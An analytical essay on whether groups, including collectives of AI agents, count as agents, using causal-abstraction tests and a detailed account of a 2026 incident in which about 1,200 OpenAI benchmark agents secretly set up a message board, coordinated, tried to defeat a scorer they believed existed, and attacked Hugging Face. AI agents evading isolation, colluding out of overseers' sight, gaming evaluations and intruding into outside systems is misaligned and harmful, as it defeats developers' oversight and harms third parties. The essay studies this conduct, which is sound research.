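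Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, and a quarter of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenters then put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to choosing left, they have evidence that it was going right in order to get cheese.

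By this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction between a trained program whose policy no longer changes and the training process that produced it.

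Jørgensen and colleagues represent such cases as causal games, a framework from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A causal game is a diagram that shows each agent's decisions, what the agent knows when making them, what the agent wants and what depends on chance, with arrows for causal influence. Their version also includes the agents' decision rules, so a modeller can ask how one agent's rule would change if another's did. An agent's rule is a best response if no other rule would give the agent a higher expected utility, given everyone else's rules. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium when all of them are playing best responses.

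### Two routes to the same prediction

A detailed causal model of a group represents its members' decisions, and the interpreter proposes a simpler model in which the group itself decides. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if it correctly predicts what the detailed model does, including under interventions. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) give the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and voters in the same group are equally likely to respond to a given advertisement. A political scientist can replace the 99 votes with three group totals and still predict how each advertisement affects the result. But she can't use the simpler model to predict the effect of bribing a particular voter, because it doesn't represent individual voters.

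The test compares two routes. Suppose an auditor convinces Ana and Ben that costs will stay level. One way to predict the consequences is to work out how each director will now vote, apply the committee's procedure, and summarise the result as a price. The other is to translate the auditor's visit into a change in the company, such as lower confidence that costs will rise, and ask what a rational company with that belief would charge. In symbols, if *y* is an intervention on the members, τ summarises what they do, and ω translates the intervention to the group level, the condition is

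τ(what the members do under *y*) = what the group does under ω(*y*).

Where chance is involved, the two sides must have the same probabilities. The condition must hold for every intervention that ω can translate, and also when nobody intervenes.

Jørgensen and colleagues call their approach "black-box", the kind that Corver rejects, but it is less black-box than the name suggests, because the investigator has to know enough about the members to change what they want or how they decide. Strohmaier allows his outside observer less knowledge than this.

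Surprisingly, a group can also fail the condition when its members share a goal. Suppose two programs must each choose a file format. The result is worth 1 to each program if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent controlling both would choose the new format. But if both programs are using the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so the old format is an equilibrium too. The group-level model predicts one outcome where the detailed model allows two, so the pair fails the test. Jørgensen and colleagues, who give this example without the file formats, show that the pair would pass if each program chose as though the other would adapt to its choice. So a shared goal isn't enough for group agency on this criterion, and whether a group passes depends on which kind of rationality the investigator assumes.

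### Agents that don't care about anything

Anything can count as an agent if the interpreter is free to choose its utility function. If she says that a lectern values every outcome equally, then staying put is a best response, and so is anything else it might have done. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such an ascription never yields a false prediction because it yields no substantive predictions.

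They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its rule for acting changes in at least one situation where other parts of the world work differently. This excludes the lectern and the rock, but it doesn't quite exclude constant utility. A committee that changed its pricing rule whenever the building's owners changed their cleaning contract would satisfy the definition, and it could still be interpreted as valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent has no reason not to change its rule this way. The interpreter still has to ascribe aims that rule something out, because the definition doesn't supply them.

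According to Proposition 16 in their paper, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each of its components follows a fixed rule that no change elsewhere would alter, because the group then follows such a rule too. The proposition requires that every change in the group-level model correspond to some possible change among the components, and that the model not lump together different pieces of information the group acts on.

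An example shows why the last requirement matters. A company's pricing program sets prices based only on what its first supplier charges, but an observer models the company as responding to the average charge of its two suppliers. For months the first supplier charges more than the second, and the company's prices are high. Then the second supplier becomes the more expensive one, and the company lowers its prices although the average hasn't changed. The company seems to have adopted a new policy, but the program has followed the same rule throughout.

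The proposition implies that a group of unresponsive parts will be unresponsive, but it doesn't imply that responsive parts make up a group agent. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of a theorem that rules out group agency, and a fuller theory would have to specify when agency does emerge.

### The actor and the critic

Their clearest positive case is a common kind of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action, which leads to some state of the world and perhaps to a reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility rises as its squared error falls. Neither part has the reward itself as its goal.

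Suppose there are two actions and two states. The left-hand action leads to the good state 10% of the time and the right-hand action 80% of the time. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 for the left-hand action and 0.76 for the right-hand one, so the actor goes right. If someone swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the accurate predictions become 0.83 and 0.34, and the actor goes left. An observer who did not know about the critic could have predicted both choices by assuming that the whole program wants reward.

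Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that one could model the program as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a causal abstraction of the two-part one, whatever the probabilities. This solves a puzzle about incentives. A standard method for reading an agent's incentives off a diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the state of the world, yet the program as a whole plainly influences it to get reward.

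The single-agent model doesn't cover every intervention. If somebody tampered with the critic so that it always predicted 0.9 for the left-hand action, the actor would go left however little reward it brought, and the observer who thought the program wanted reward would be wrong. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the single-agent model contains no critic and so has no translation for that intervention. But whether the program "wants" reward then depends partly on which interventions one chooses to consider. The program is also an unusual group, because the abstraction keeps the actor's choice and leaves out the critic instead of combining the decisions of several members.

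### Countries as single agents

To combine many members, Jørgensen and colleagues turn to countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. At the group level, country *c* pollutes *q*_c and has the utility

U_c = A_c *q*_c − B_c *q*_c² − D_c Q²,

where Q is the total pollution of all countries. A is what the country gains from its first units of pollution, B makes further units less valuable, and D measures how much it suffers from the world total. The country does best where a small change in *q*_c would make no difference, which is where A_c − 2B_c *q*_c − 2D_c Q = 0. Rearranging gives its best response:

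*q*_c = A_c/(2B_c) − (D_c/B_c) Q.

Adding these up over all the countries and solving for Q gives the total in equilibrium:

Q = ½ Σ(A_c/B_c) ÷ (1 + Σ(D_c/B_c)).

If two countries each have A = 4, B = 1 and D = 0.5, total pollution is ½ × 8 ÷ 2 = 2, and each country pollutes 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit. If a tax then reduces the first country's A to 2, total pollution falls to ½ × 6 ÷ 2 = 1.5. The first country pollutes 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 units and the second 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. The second country's preferences haven't changed, but it pollutes more because the world is now cleaner and an extra unit does it less harm. Thinking of countries as agents is useful because it lets an observer make predictions like this without knowing anything about the second country's citizens.

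In the simulation, five countries have 1,000 citizens between them. Each citizen's utility has the same form as a country's, with randomly chosen parameters. An intervention makes pollution slightly less attractive to citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to act as ω, translating changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. Their baseline was a forecast that no intervention would have any effect.

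They compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, and payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. Under median voting, the country chooses the median of the levels its citizens want. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

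| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

For citizens with average parameters, total pollution comes to about 8 units, so the first two errors are small in absolute terms as well.

The VCG result confirms what Jørgensen and colleagues could already prove. When citizens' utilities all have this form, their sum does too, so a country that maximises the sum is exactly the agent that the group-level model describes. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect training, not from irrationality in the countries.

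Median voting was not guaranteed to fit, which makes the second row more interesting. But the fit is weaker evidence of agency than it seems, because the network is very flexible. In the two-country case, an observer could also explain the figures of 0.25 and 1.25 by supposing that neither country cares about the world total. With D = 0 and B = 1, each country pollutes A/2, so A was 2 for both countries before the tax, and 0.5 for the first and 2.5 for the second afterwards. This explanation is implausible, since it implies that taxing the first country's citizens gave the second country a greater taste for pollution. But it fits the figures perfectly, and a similar explanation could be found for any other pair.

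The simulation doesn't rule out such stories. The network takes in the changes to all 1,000 citizens and returns a value of A/B for each country, so it can adjust one country's preferences in response to a tax on another's citizens. The low error therefore shows mainly that pollution depends on citizens' preferences in a way a network can learn. A network trained to predict pollution directly, without assigning preferences to countries, might do just as well. It would be a more demanding baseline than a forecast of no change.

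A stricter test would keep a country's ascribed preferences fixed unless someone intervenes on its own citizens. The 1.25 would then be a prediction that could turn out wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues come close to this when they estimate D/B for each country from how its pollution varies with the world total across ten interventions that leave its citizens alone. Checking whether the estimate also predicts the country's reactions in new cases would give us better evidence about its agency than the errors in the table do.

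### How free should the translation be?

The difficulty goes beyond this simulation. Beckers and Halpern warned that choosing the translation of interventions separately from the summary of outcomes can hide important differences between two models. Jørgensen and colleagues impose few general restrictions on ω and think any others should depend on the context. That is reasonable, but it means a claim to have found a group agent is only as good as the restrictions the investigator chose.

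Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks have met an extreme version of this problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. The learned translations also worked on new test data, so testing on held-out data is not a complete safeguard. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the philosophical consequence that every network would implement every algorithm if nothing constrained the translation.

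These results are about what happens inside neural networks, not groups, and they don't show that every crowd is an agent. But the problem is familiar to interpretivists, since an interpreter with too much freedom can make almost any company look rational. A translation from members to group needs limits too. For example, one could penalise a complicated ω, as Dennett's measure of compression penalises a long list of exceptions.

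### What the dictator's failure means

The random dictator's country behaves perfectly rationally on any one occasion, although it may seem to show what happens when a group isn't an agent. Its pollution is a best response for whichever citizen is in charge. But a different citizen takes over on the next occasion, and the country then seems to want something else, much as Moen's political party does when its coalitions shift.

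Some of the error is due to chance. The network returns one forecast for each intervention and can't predict who will win the draw. It would also do badly at predicting a person who chose restaurants by rolling dice, even if that were her stable policy. The original condition compares probabilities, so it allows a group-level model in which a country's preferences vary at random. The simulation instead scores single forecasts, in the spirit of *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which relaxes the exact condition so that a simpler model may be slightly wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore conclude that it is hard to learn a translation for this rule, and don't claim to have proved that no such country is an agent.

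All the citizens are simulated, and they have no reason to lie about what they want. Under VCG, the payments make it in their interest to be honest. Under median voting, a citizen who exaggerates can only leave the result unchanged or move it further from the level she prefers. So the simulation doesn't test Moen's worry that tactical votes make a group's attitudes incoherent.

The citizens also vote on a single number, so the discursive dilemma can't arise. It could if they voted separately on pollution, factory output and spending on filters, where any two determine the third. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) examine decisions about such connected quantities and confirm that taking the median on each can produce an inconsistent set. They still think the median method does reasonably well overall when they also consider how easily voters can manipulate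 it and how well it tracks the truth.

The citizens also don't deliberate. Nobody in these countries offers a reason, holds the country to what it decided last year or notices that two of its policies conflict. A country could pass the test without having what Rovane would call a rational point of view. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that agency may involve more than rational, goal-driven behaviour, and they offer the simulation as a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions.

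### Groups of language models

An appendix to the paper discusses how the criterion might apply to language models but reports no experiments. One possible application is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a judge can spot their mistakes. The method relies on the two systems opposing each other. If they instead behaved together like a single agent with a goal other than the truth, the judge could no longer trust the exchange. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help rule this out.

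The proposition is hard to apply directly to language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so in one sense it follows a single fixed rule, and the proposition would imply that no group of such models is a non-trivial agent. But these models also change what they do when told that circumstances have changed. Whether this counts as a new rule or as the old rule with a new input depends on how the investigator draws the diagram. The paper's equilibrium models also leave out the process by which agents adjust to one another, which may never reach equilibrium.

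Experimenters have measured coordination among language models by other methods. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked when an AI collective is more than a collection of individuals. In his guessing game, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many agents are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so agents that always guessed the same number as one another could never hit a target of 47. If they all lower their guesses when the total is too high and all raise them when it is too low, they may keep overshooting indefinitely. The agents therefore need to differ from one another in ways that help the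 group reach the target.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. Picture a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one tells you nothing about the lamp, but knowing both tells you everything. One of his measures compares how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next with how well the individual guesses predict it:

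S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).

Here V_t is the group's error in round *t*, X_{k,t} is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next round better than its members' separate contributions do.

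He ran 200 groups under each of three conditions: plain instructions, a made-up personality and biography for each agent, and the same personalities and biographies plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. With the groups pooled, synergy was higher than in shuffled data under all three conditions. On the first test, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the usual 5% level, fewer than chance would produce if the test were perfectly calibrated.

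The instruction to think about the others made a clearer difference on another measure, how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error. After Riedl corrected for chance and for trends over time, the guesses predicted almost nothing under the first two conditions. With the instruction, they predicted the error reliably, and agents also took on more distinct roles. But three agents together predicted the error no better than the best pair among them. Riedl attributes the stability mostly to agents lining up with the same feedback, so the groups that looked most like a unit did so largely because their members' behaviour overlapped.

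They were also not significantly more likely to hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy, the information that several agents each carry, predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both. Llama 70B, Gemini and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, although some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about what to guess. The small Llama 8B mostly kept overshooting. These results all come from one simple game.

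*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This gives people who claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts something definite to check. But whether a team has synergy is a different question from whether it is an agent. The lamp and its two switches have synergy but no aims. A committee whose members all know and do the same thing might have very little synergy, and an observer could still predict it well by treating it as one agent. Riedl himself warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy.

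### When one copy is enough

Many AI collectives consist of copies of one model, so an observer has a simpler alternative to interpreting the group, which is to ask a single copy what it thinks. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared a model's answers to direct questions with the majority view that a group of agents built on that model reached by discussion. The group's conclusion often matched what the model already tended to say, even when the agents had started from different evidence and positions. The groups also lost relevant facts during discussion. In a set of cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts, the group's final judgement was wrong 19.2% of the time.

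If one copy's answer predicts the group's, ascribing a belief to the group adds little. It adds more when the two answers differ, but a lost fact explains those differences better. Similar models could also make matching choices without any discussion. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests more than 20 models on games in which players must coordinate without communicating, for instance by picking whichever option stands out. Matching choices don't make two programs a group agent, just as two strangers don't become one by both choosing the station clock as a meeting place.

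*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) measures something closer to Rovane's standard. It takes an index that other researchers had validated on nineteen citizens' assemblies and applies it to groups of language models. The index measures how consistently people's reasons relate to their conclusions across the whole group, not how politely they talk. The paper describes the models' collective reasoning as "procedurally excellent but epistemically shallow". The models discussed things well, but this is poor evidence that they were working out together what their reasons implied.

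A group's conduct can also differ from that of its members without the group having an aim of its own. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to simulated consultancies and software teams made up of AI agents. These organizations met business goals better than single agents did, but followed the ethical standards set for them less closely. The transcripts suggest that agents working on a narrow part of the task lost sight of ethical constraints on the whole task, and that agents who behaved well failed to correct the others. An interpreter might therefore be wrong to conclude that such an organization cares more about profit than about ethics.

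Experimenters could help to distinguish these explanations by repeating the constraints in the instructions for every part of the task. If the agents had merely lost sight of the constraints, the misconduct should mostly disappear. If the organization behaves like an agent that puts profit first, it should find another way around the constraints whenever they cost money.

A large number of agents doesn't seem to be enough to produce a group agent. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. The agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with, none had lasting influence, and the network reached no stable consensus. Proposition 16 doesn't strictly apply, because the agents may have responded to other things. But an interpreter would find little to ascribe to the network as a whole.

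None of these experiments applies the two-route test, though Riedl's game would be a convenient place to try it. An experimenter could tell the agents that a total above the target will now be penalized twice as heavily as one equally far below it. A single rational agent that was unsure of the target would then aim lower. The experimenter could calculate how much lower, then compare that prediction with what the ten agents do and with a forecast based on questioning one copy alone. The test is harder to apply when someone investigates a group of agents only after it has caused trouble, because the investigator usually has only a record of what the agents did and can't rerun events with different incentives.

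## What does the account add when the members are AI agents?

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. Investigators later read the messages and much of the agents' written reasoning, though they couldn't rerun the events with different incentives. An interpretivist asking whether the collective was a group agent has to work from the same material. Earlier writing about AI and agency is of limited help, because most of it is about whether a single system is an agent.

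### One system or many

In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems to companies. Both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives, so both raise the question of whether some human is always responsible for what they do. List tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions be responsible moral agents with limited rights and legal personhood. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability. Anyone who accepts that companies have beliefs will find it harder to deny them to a machine merely because it isn't human. But List compares a single AI system to a company, and twelve hundred AI systems are more like twelve hundred people, who may or may not have organised themselves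 into a company.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the intentional stance to AI systems such as chatbots and self-driving cars. He asks whether we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and goals, chooses between options, and acts because of those beliefs and goals. He treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett, in *True Believers*, treats it as what agency consists in.

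List requires two things to show that an intention caused an action: the agent would not have acted without the intention, and with it the agent would also have acted in similar circumstances. The same test could be applied to a group's plan. The plan caused an AI agent to join an attack only if the agent would have stayed out without the plan and, with the plan, would have joined even if some details had been different. But a single persuasive message could also meet both conditions, so meeting them wouldn't show that the group itself intended anything.

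Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sorts agents by whether their agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Separating legal from moral agency lets a lawyer ask whether an AI system could be liable without first showing that it is a moral agent. Fourie discusses AI systems as individual non-human agents, and gives corporations and states as examples of collective ones. OpenAI's agents would presumably count as a collective agent, like a corporation, if they formed a group agent, and as 1,200 separate individuals if they didn't. The typology doesn't provide a way to tell whether they formed one. For a corporation, registration settles that question legally, but these agents had nothing like it.

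Horn, Hallin and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional State-Ascription in Multi-Agent Systems*, make claims about both single machines and a group of them, based on a fleet of unmanned underwater vehicles at the University of Idaho that search for objects that may be mines. The vehicles exchange 13-bit messages, of which there can be at most 8,192, about things like their role in the fleet and their current task. When a message goes missing, a vehicle can infer its probable content. Since vehicles make mistakes, each also has to distinguish what another vehicle believes from what is true. Horn and colleagues conclude that the vehicles take the intentional stance towards one another, and that we should take it towards them. The physics is far too complicated for us to use instead, and the design stance offers no real alternative, because the engineers designed the vehicles as agents with beliefs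 and goals.

For the fleet, Horn and colleagues rely on earlier work by Ray and colleagues, who argued that the vehicles can map an area only by cooperating and exchanging information, so making the map is something the fleet does. Horn and colleagues also respond to the objection that a part of an agent can't itself be an agent, just as a person's hand has no beliefs. They reply that the immune system acts on information the person doesn't have, and that football teams have goals without depriving the players of theirs. They add that belief comes in degrees, so a simple vehicle can have beliefs to a lesser degree than people do.

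That answers the objection about parts, but the argument for the fleet is weaker than the one for the vehicles. Moen's redundancy objection applies to the fleet, because an engineer who can predict the map from the vehicles' programs and messages does not need to ascribe a goal to the fleet as well. She would have more reason to ascribe one if the vehicles reorganised themselves to finish the map after some of them were lost, or after readings contradicted the fleet's plan.

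### What happened on the message board

Unlike the Idaho fleet, which got its mission from the engineers, OpenAI's agents had no joint mission assigned to them. The main evidence about how they came to work together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI.

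OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can exploit a given software flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks worked out how to leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

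The agents soon knew which answer the scoring program expected for each task. They didn't just submit it, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had set up no such check, but hundreds of agents worked for days on ways to get past one, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR writes that "the board" believed the scorer would make this check, much as a newspaper might write that Ford believes its customers care about fuel costs.

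### Three readings

The simplest reading is that there were only many agents with the same goal, each trying to pass its own task. A second is that they had a common attitude, meaning that each wanted to fool the scorer, believed that the others wanted to, and so on. A third is that the board had a corporate attitude, an intention of its own that its members carried out. The table gives a prediction for each reading, inferred from the definitions. METR did not set out to test these predictions.

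| | Members leave or arrive | Evidence counts against the plan | Subgroups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal | Newcomers do whatever helps their own task, and most unfinished projects lapse | Each agent changes course when it happens to learn of the evidence | Each subgroup does what suits it |
| Common attitude | The attitude lasts while everyone present has it and expects it of the others | Agents change course together once the evidence is public | The attitude lapses, and nothing decides between the subgroups |
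| Corporate attitude | Newcomers take over unfinished work and honour earlier commitments | The group drops the plan and whatever depended on it | A rule settles the dispute, and the losers comply |

### Members leave and arrive

About ten hours after an agent founded the board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent over its notes. The newcomer became the board's chief coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of them. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

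Projects could also outlast the agents who started them. Some agents tested the scorer with experiments whose results could reach the board only after the experimenter had stopped running. The first round of these experiments lapsed on 9 July. The coordinator later decided that the work mattered, appointed new owners for it, and had them recruit agents that were nearly out of budget. Later experimenters used what an earlier one had learned just before it stopped. An agent that cared only about its own task would still have had a reason to read other agents' notes, but much less reason to run an experiment from which only others could learn.

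The events of 12 July are harder to fit to the corporate reading. At around 01:30 a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside their control shut them down. By early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had gone, and work on the attack fell sharply. This is a difficulty for the corporate reading because one might expect a well-organised group to replace its leaders and carry on. However, far fewer agents were left, and they had learned little about the scorer from the attack, so a sensible group might have cut back anyway.

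On 13 July another agent was coordinating much of what remained, and the surviving agents had returned to an older project. Later, another set of agents found the board and adopted a way of signing messages that the first set had introduced. The board's conventions clearly survived a change of members, but it is less clear that any intention did.

### Evidence against the plan

The agents' working environments sometimes reset without warning, and the board put a lot of effort into finding out why. An early theory was that memory errors caused the resets, but it fell out of favour because agents reported resets it didn't explain. One agent predicted the next wave of resets from very little data, and others soon pointed out that the prediction had failed. In another case, an agent tried to force a reset on itself and was never heard from again. Over the next ten minutes, the others went from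 worrying about it to telling everyone not to repeat the experiment.

A common attitude explains this well, because each reader of a public warning learns about the danger and also learns that the other readers know. A corporate attitude would require the board to revise its plans along with its forecasts, and there is less evidence of that. One agent wrongly predicted a wave of resets and persuaded others to hurry their experiments to finish before it. One member's belief could therefore change what others did, as it would in a group that reasons from its earlier conclusions, but nobody seems to have been responsible for checking such beliefs first.

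The attack didn't depend on any single plan that evidence could have refuted. The chief coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ones running its own task. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it seems to have lost interest, though its run ended shortly afterwards and it may just have used up its budget. Many of the others had joined for different reasons. METR had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of other attempts, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a post summarising the report of the same title, also gives learning about the scorer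 as the most common reason. If the figures are roughly right, most of these agents would have had some reason to join even if they cared only about their own tasks.

The false belief about the scorer is a poor test of whether the board responded to evidence, because an agent normally could not see how the scorer worked until it had submitted its answer and its run was over. But the agents' conduct makes sense to an interpreter only if they thought somebody would check. If she followed Dennett's working rule and assumed they believed the truth, she would expect them to submit their answers and stop. She can ascribe the false belief to each agent separately, though, since they drew it from the same published paper about the benchmark.

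### Vetoes and promises

Agents posted the words HOLD and VETO to stop one another from acting. In one team, only an agent that METR calls B was allowed to replace a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked up what the team had done in a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later came back and thanked D for taking over.

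In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The first agent dropped the idea and seems to have treated the veto as binding. Both agents were already using a system they had no right to use, so a general reluctance to break rules doesn't explain much of the first agent's decision.

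At other times the rules had little effect. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another complained that many agents were ignoring a hold, and a third found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. One agent judged the attack on Hugging Face to be malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal is also a problem for the common-attitude reading, which requires every member to share the aim. Counting the agent as a non-member just because it refused would make the members agree by definition.

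The agents recruited for risky experiments provide evidence on both sides. One agent promised to risk its own run, then tried for two hours to put this off. Another agent reminded it of its commitment and said that the result would save hundreds of others. The recruit decided that it was fair to go ahead, and it probably did so. This looks like a member honouring an obligation to a group. But both agents believed that the scorer would disqualify the recruit anyway, so it had little to lose by keeping its promise. The agent that had first proposed this kind of experiment cancelled its own a few minutes before submitting, because it might have lost its score if the experiment failed.

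The holds and vetoes are the best evidence for a corporate attitude, because agents that only shared a goal would have little reason to obey a stranger's veto. But these holds and vetoes applied to particular files, emails and experiments, and gave the board no way to decide what all its users should do. An interpreter who looks for the structure that makes most sense of the conduct, as Brouwer and colleagues recommend, might therefore pick out D's team rather than the board. The team had an owner for the file, a precedent to follow and a member who acted in its name, but one episode is limited evidence that the team was the agent. The board as a whole looks more like a scientific field, where people share results, copy one another's methods and sometimes join a large project, without the field intending anything.

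### Copies of one model

About 95% of the agents were instances of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. This could explain much of their apparent unity, since copies of one model with similar tasks will often do the same thing whether or not they belong to a group.

Agents can come to share a practice both because they are alike and because they influence each other, as happened with the board's mailboxes. On 9 July an agent created a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first attempt, which likeness explains well. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. Within about seven minutes an agent looked at it and decided to follow what it called a new convention, so by then the idea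 was also spreading by imitation.

The board's founder did not know that some agents had started another one five hours earlier, and OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May. One researcher added that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily. METR did not investigate this because it fell outside the agreed scope.

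The share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in, so news of the discovery clearly mattered. The agents' similarity can't explain that timing on its own, but it may explain why nearly all of them reacted to the news in the same way.

Likeness can be an alternative to group agency, but it can also make a group easier to form. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the reader was a copy of the writer with a similar task. An Idaho vehicle has to calculate what a missing message probably contained, while a copy may only have to consider what it would have written. A committee of identical directors could still divide up its work, keep a record and hold its members to that record.

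An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving a fresh copy the board's past messages but no live partners. If the copy joined the attack as readily as the others, its own response to the messages would explain most of its conduct. If it joined only when other agents answered it, assigned it work and reminded it of its promises, the interaction would matter more. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on the main model, which the company has deactivated and encrypted. The 122 transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's data allow a weaker comparison. If Sol agents kept holds and promises about as often as the other agents, similarity between copies would explain less, though the two models may have had similar training.

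### Reading the agents' reasoning

Somebody at Hugging Face who saw only the attack would have seen intruders taking private data, and might have concluded that they wanted to sell it or to find the answers to the benchmark. The agents' messages suggest that they mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. Under Strohmaier's test for what counts as a group's outward behaviour, these messages were inner workings, because the agents were dealing only with one another. An interpreter limited to outward behaviour would therefore have to ignore the evidence that best distinguishes the possible aims.

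Judging a group by its behaviour alone was already hard to defend for human committees, and it is harder for AI agents because developers often record everything the agents write. List can use these records because he treats a successful interpretation as only one kind of evidence about an agent. An interpretivist can use them too if she gives up judging by behaviour alone.

The records also have problems. Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts as tests. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, and METR warns that Sol tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. In one case, a Sol agent suggested that a deceptive act was less worrying than it looked because the board had approved it. It assumed that the board had authority, but an interpreter is supposed to find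 out whether it did. The more impressive stories of teamwork therefore deserve some suspicion until people have checked them against the transcripts.

### What separate tests would miss

Testing the agent alone on a task would not have shown whether it would risk its own run because others had asked it to. METR also thinks the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Like the Idaho fleet's map, these results needed many contributors but don't show that the contributors formed an agent. They still give developers a reason to test groups as well as individuals.

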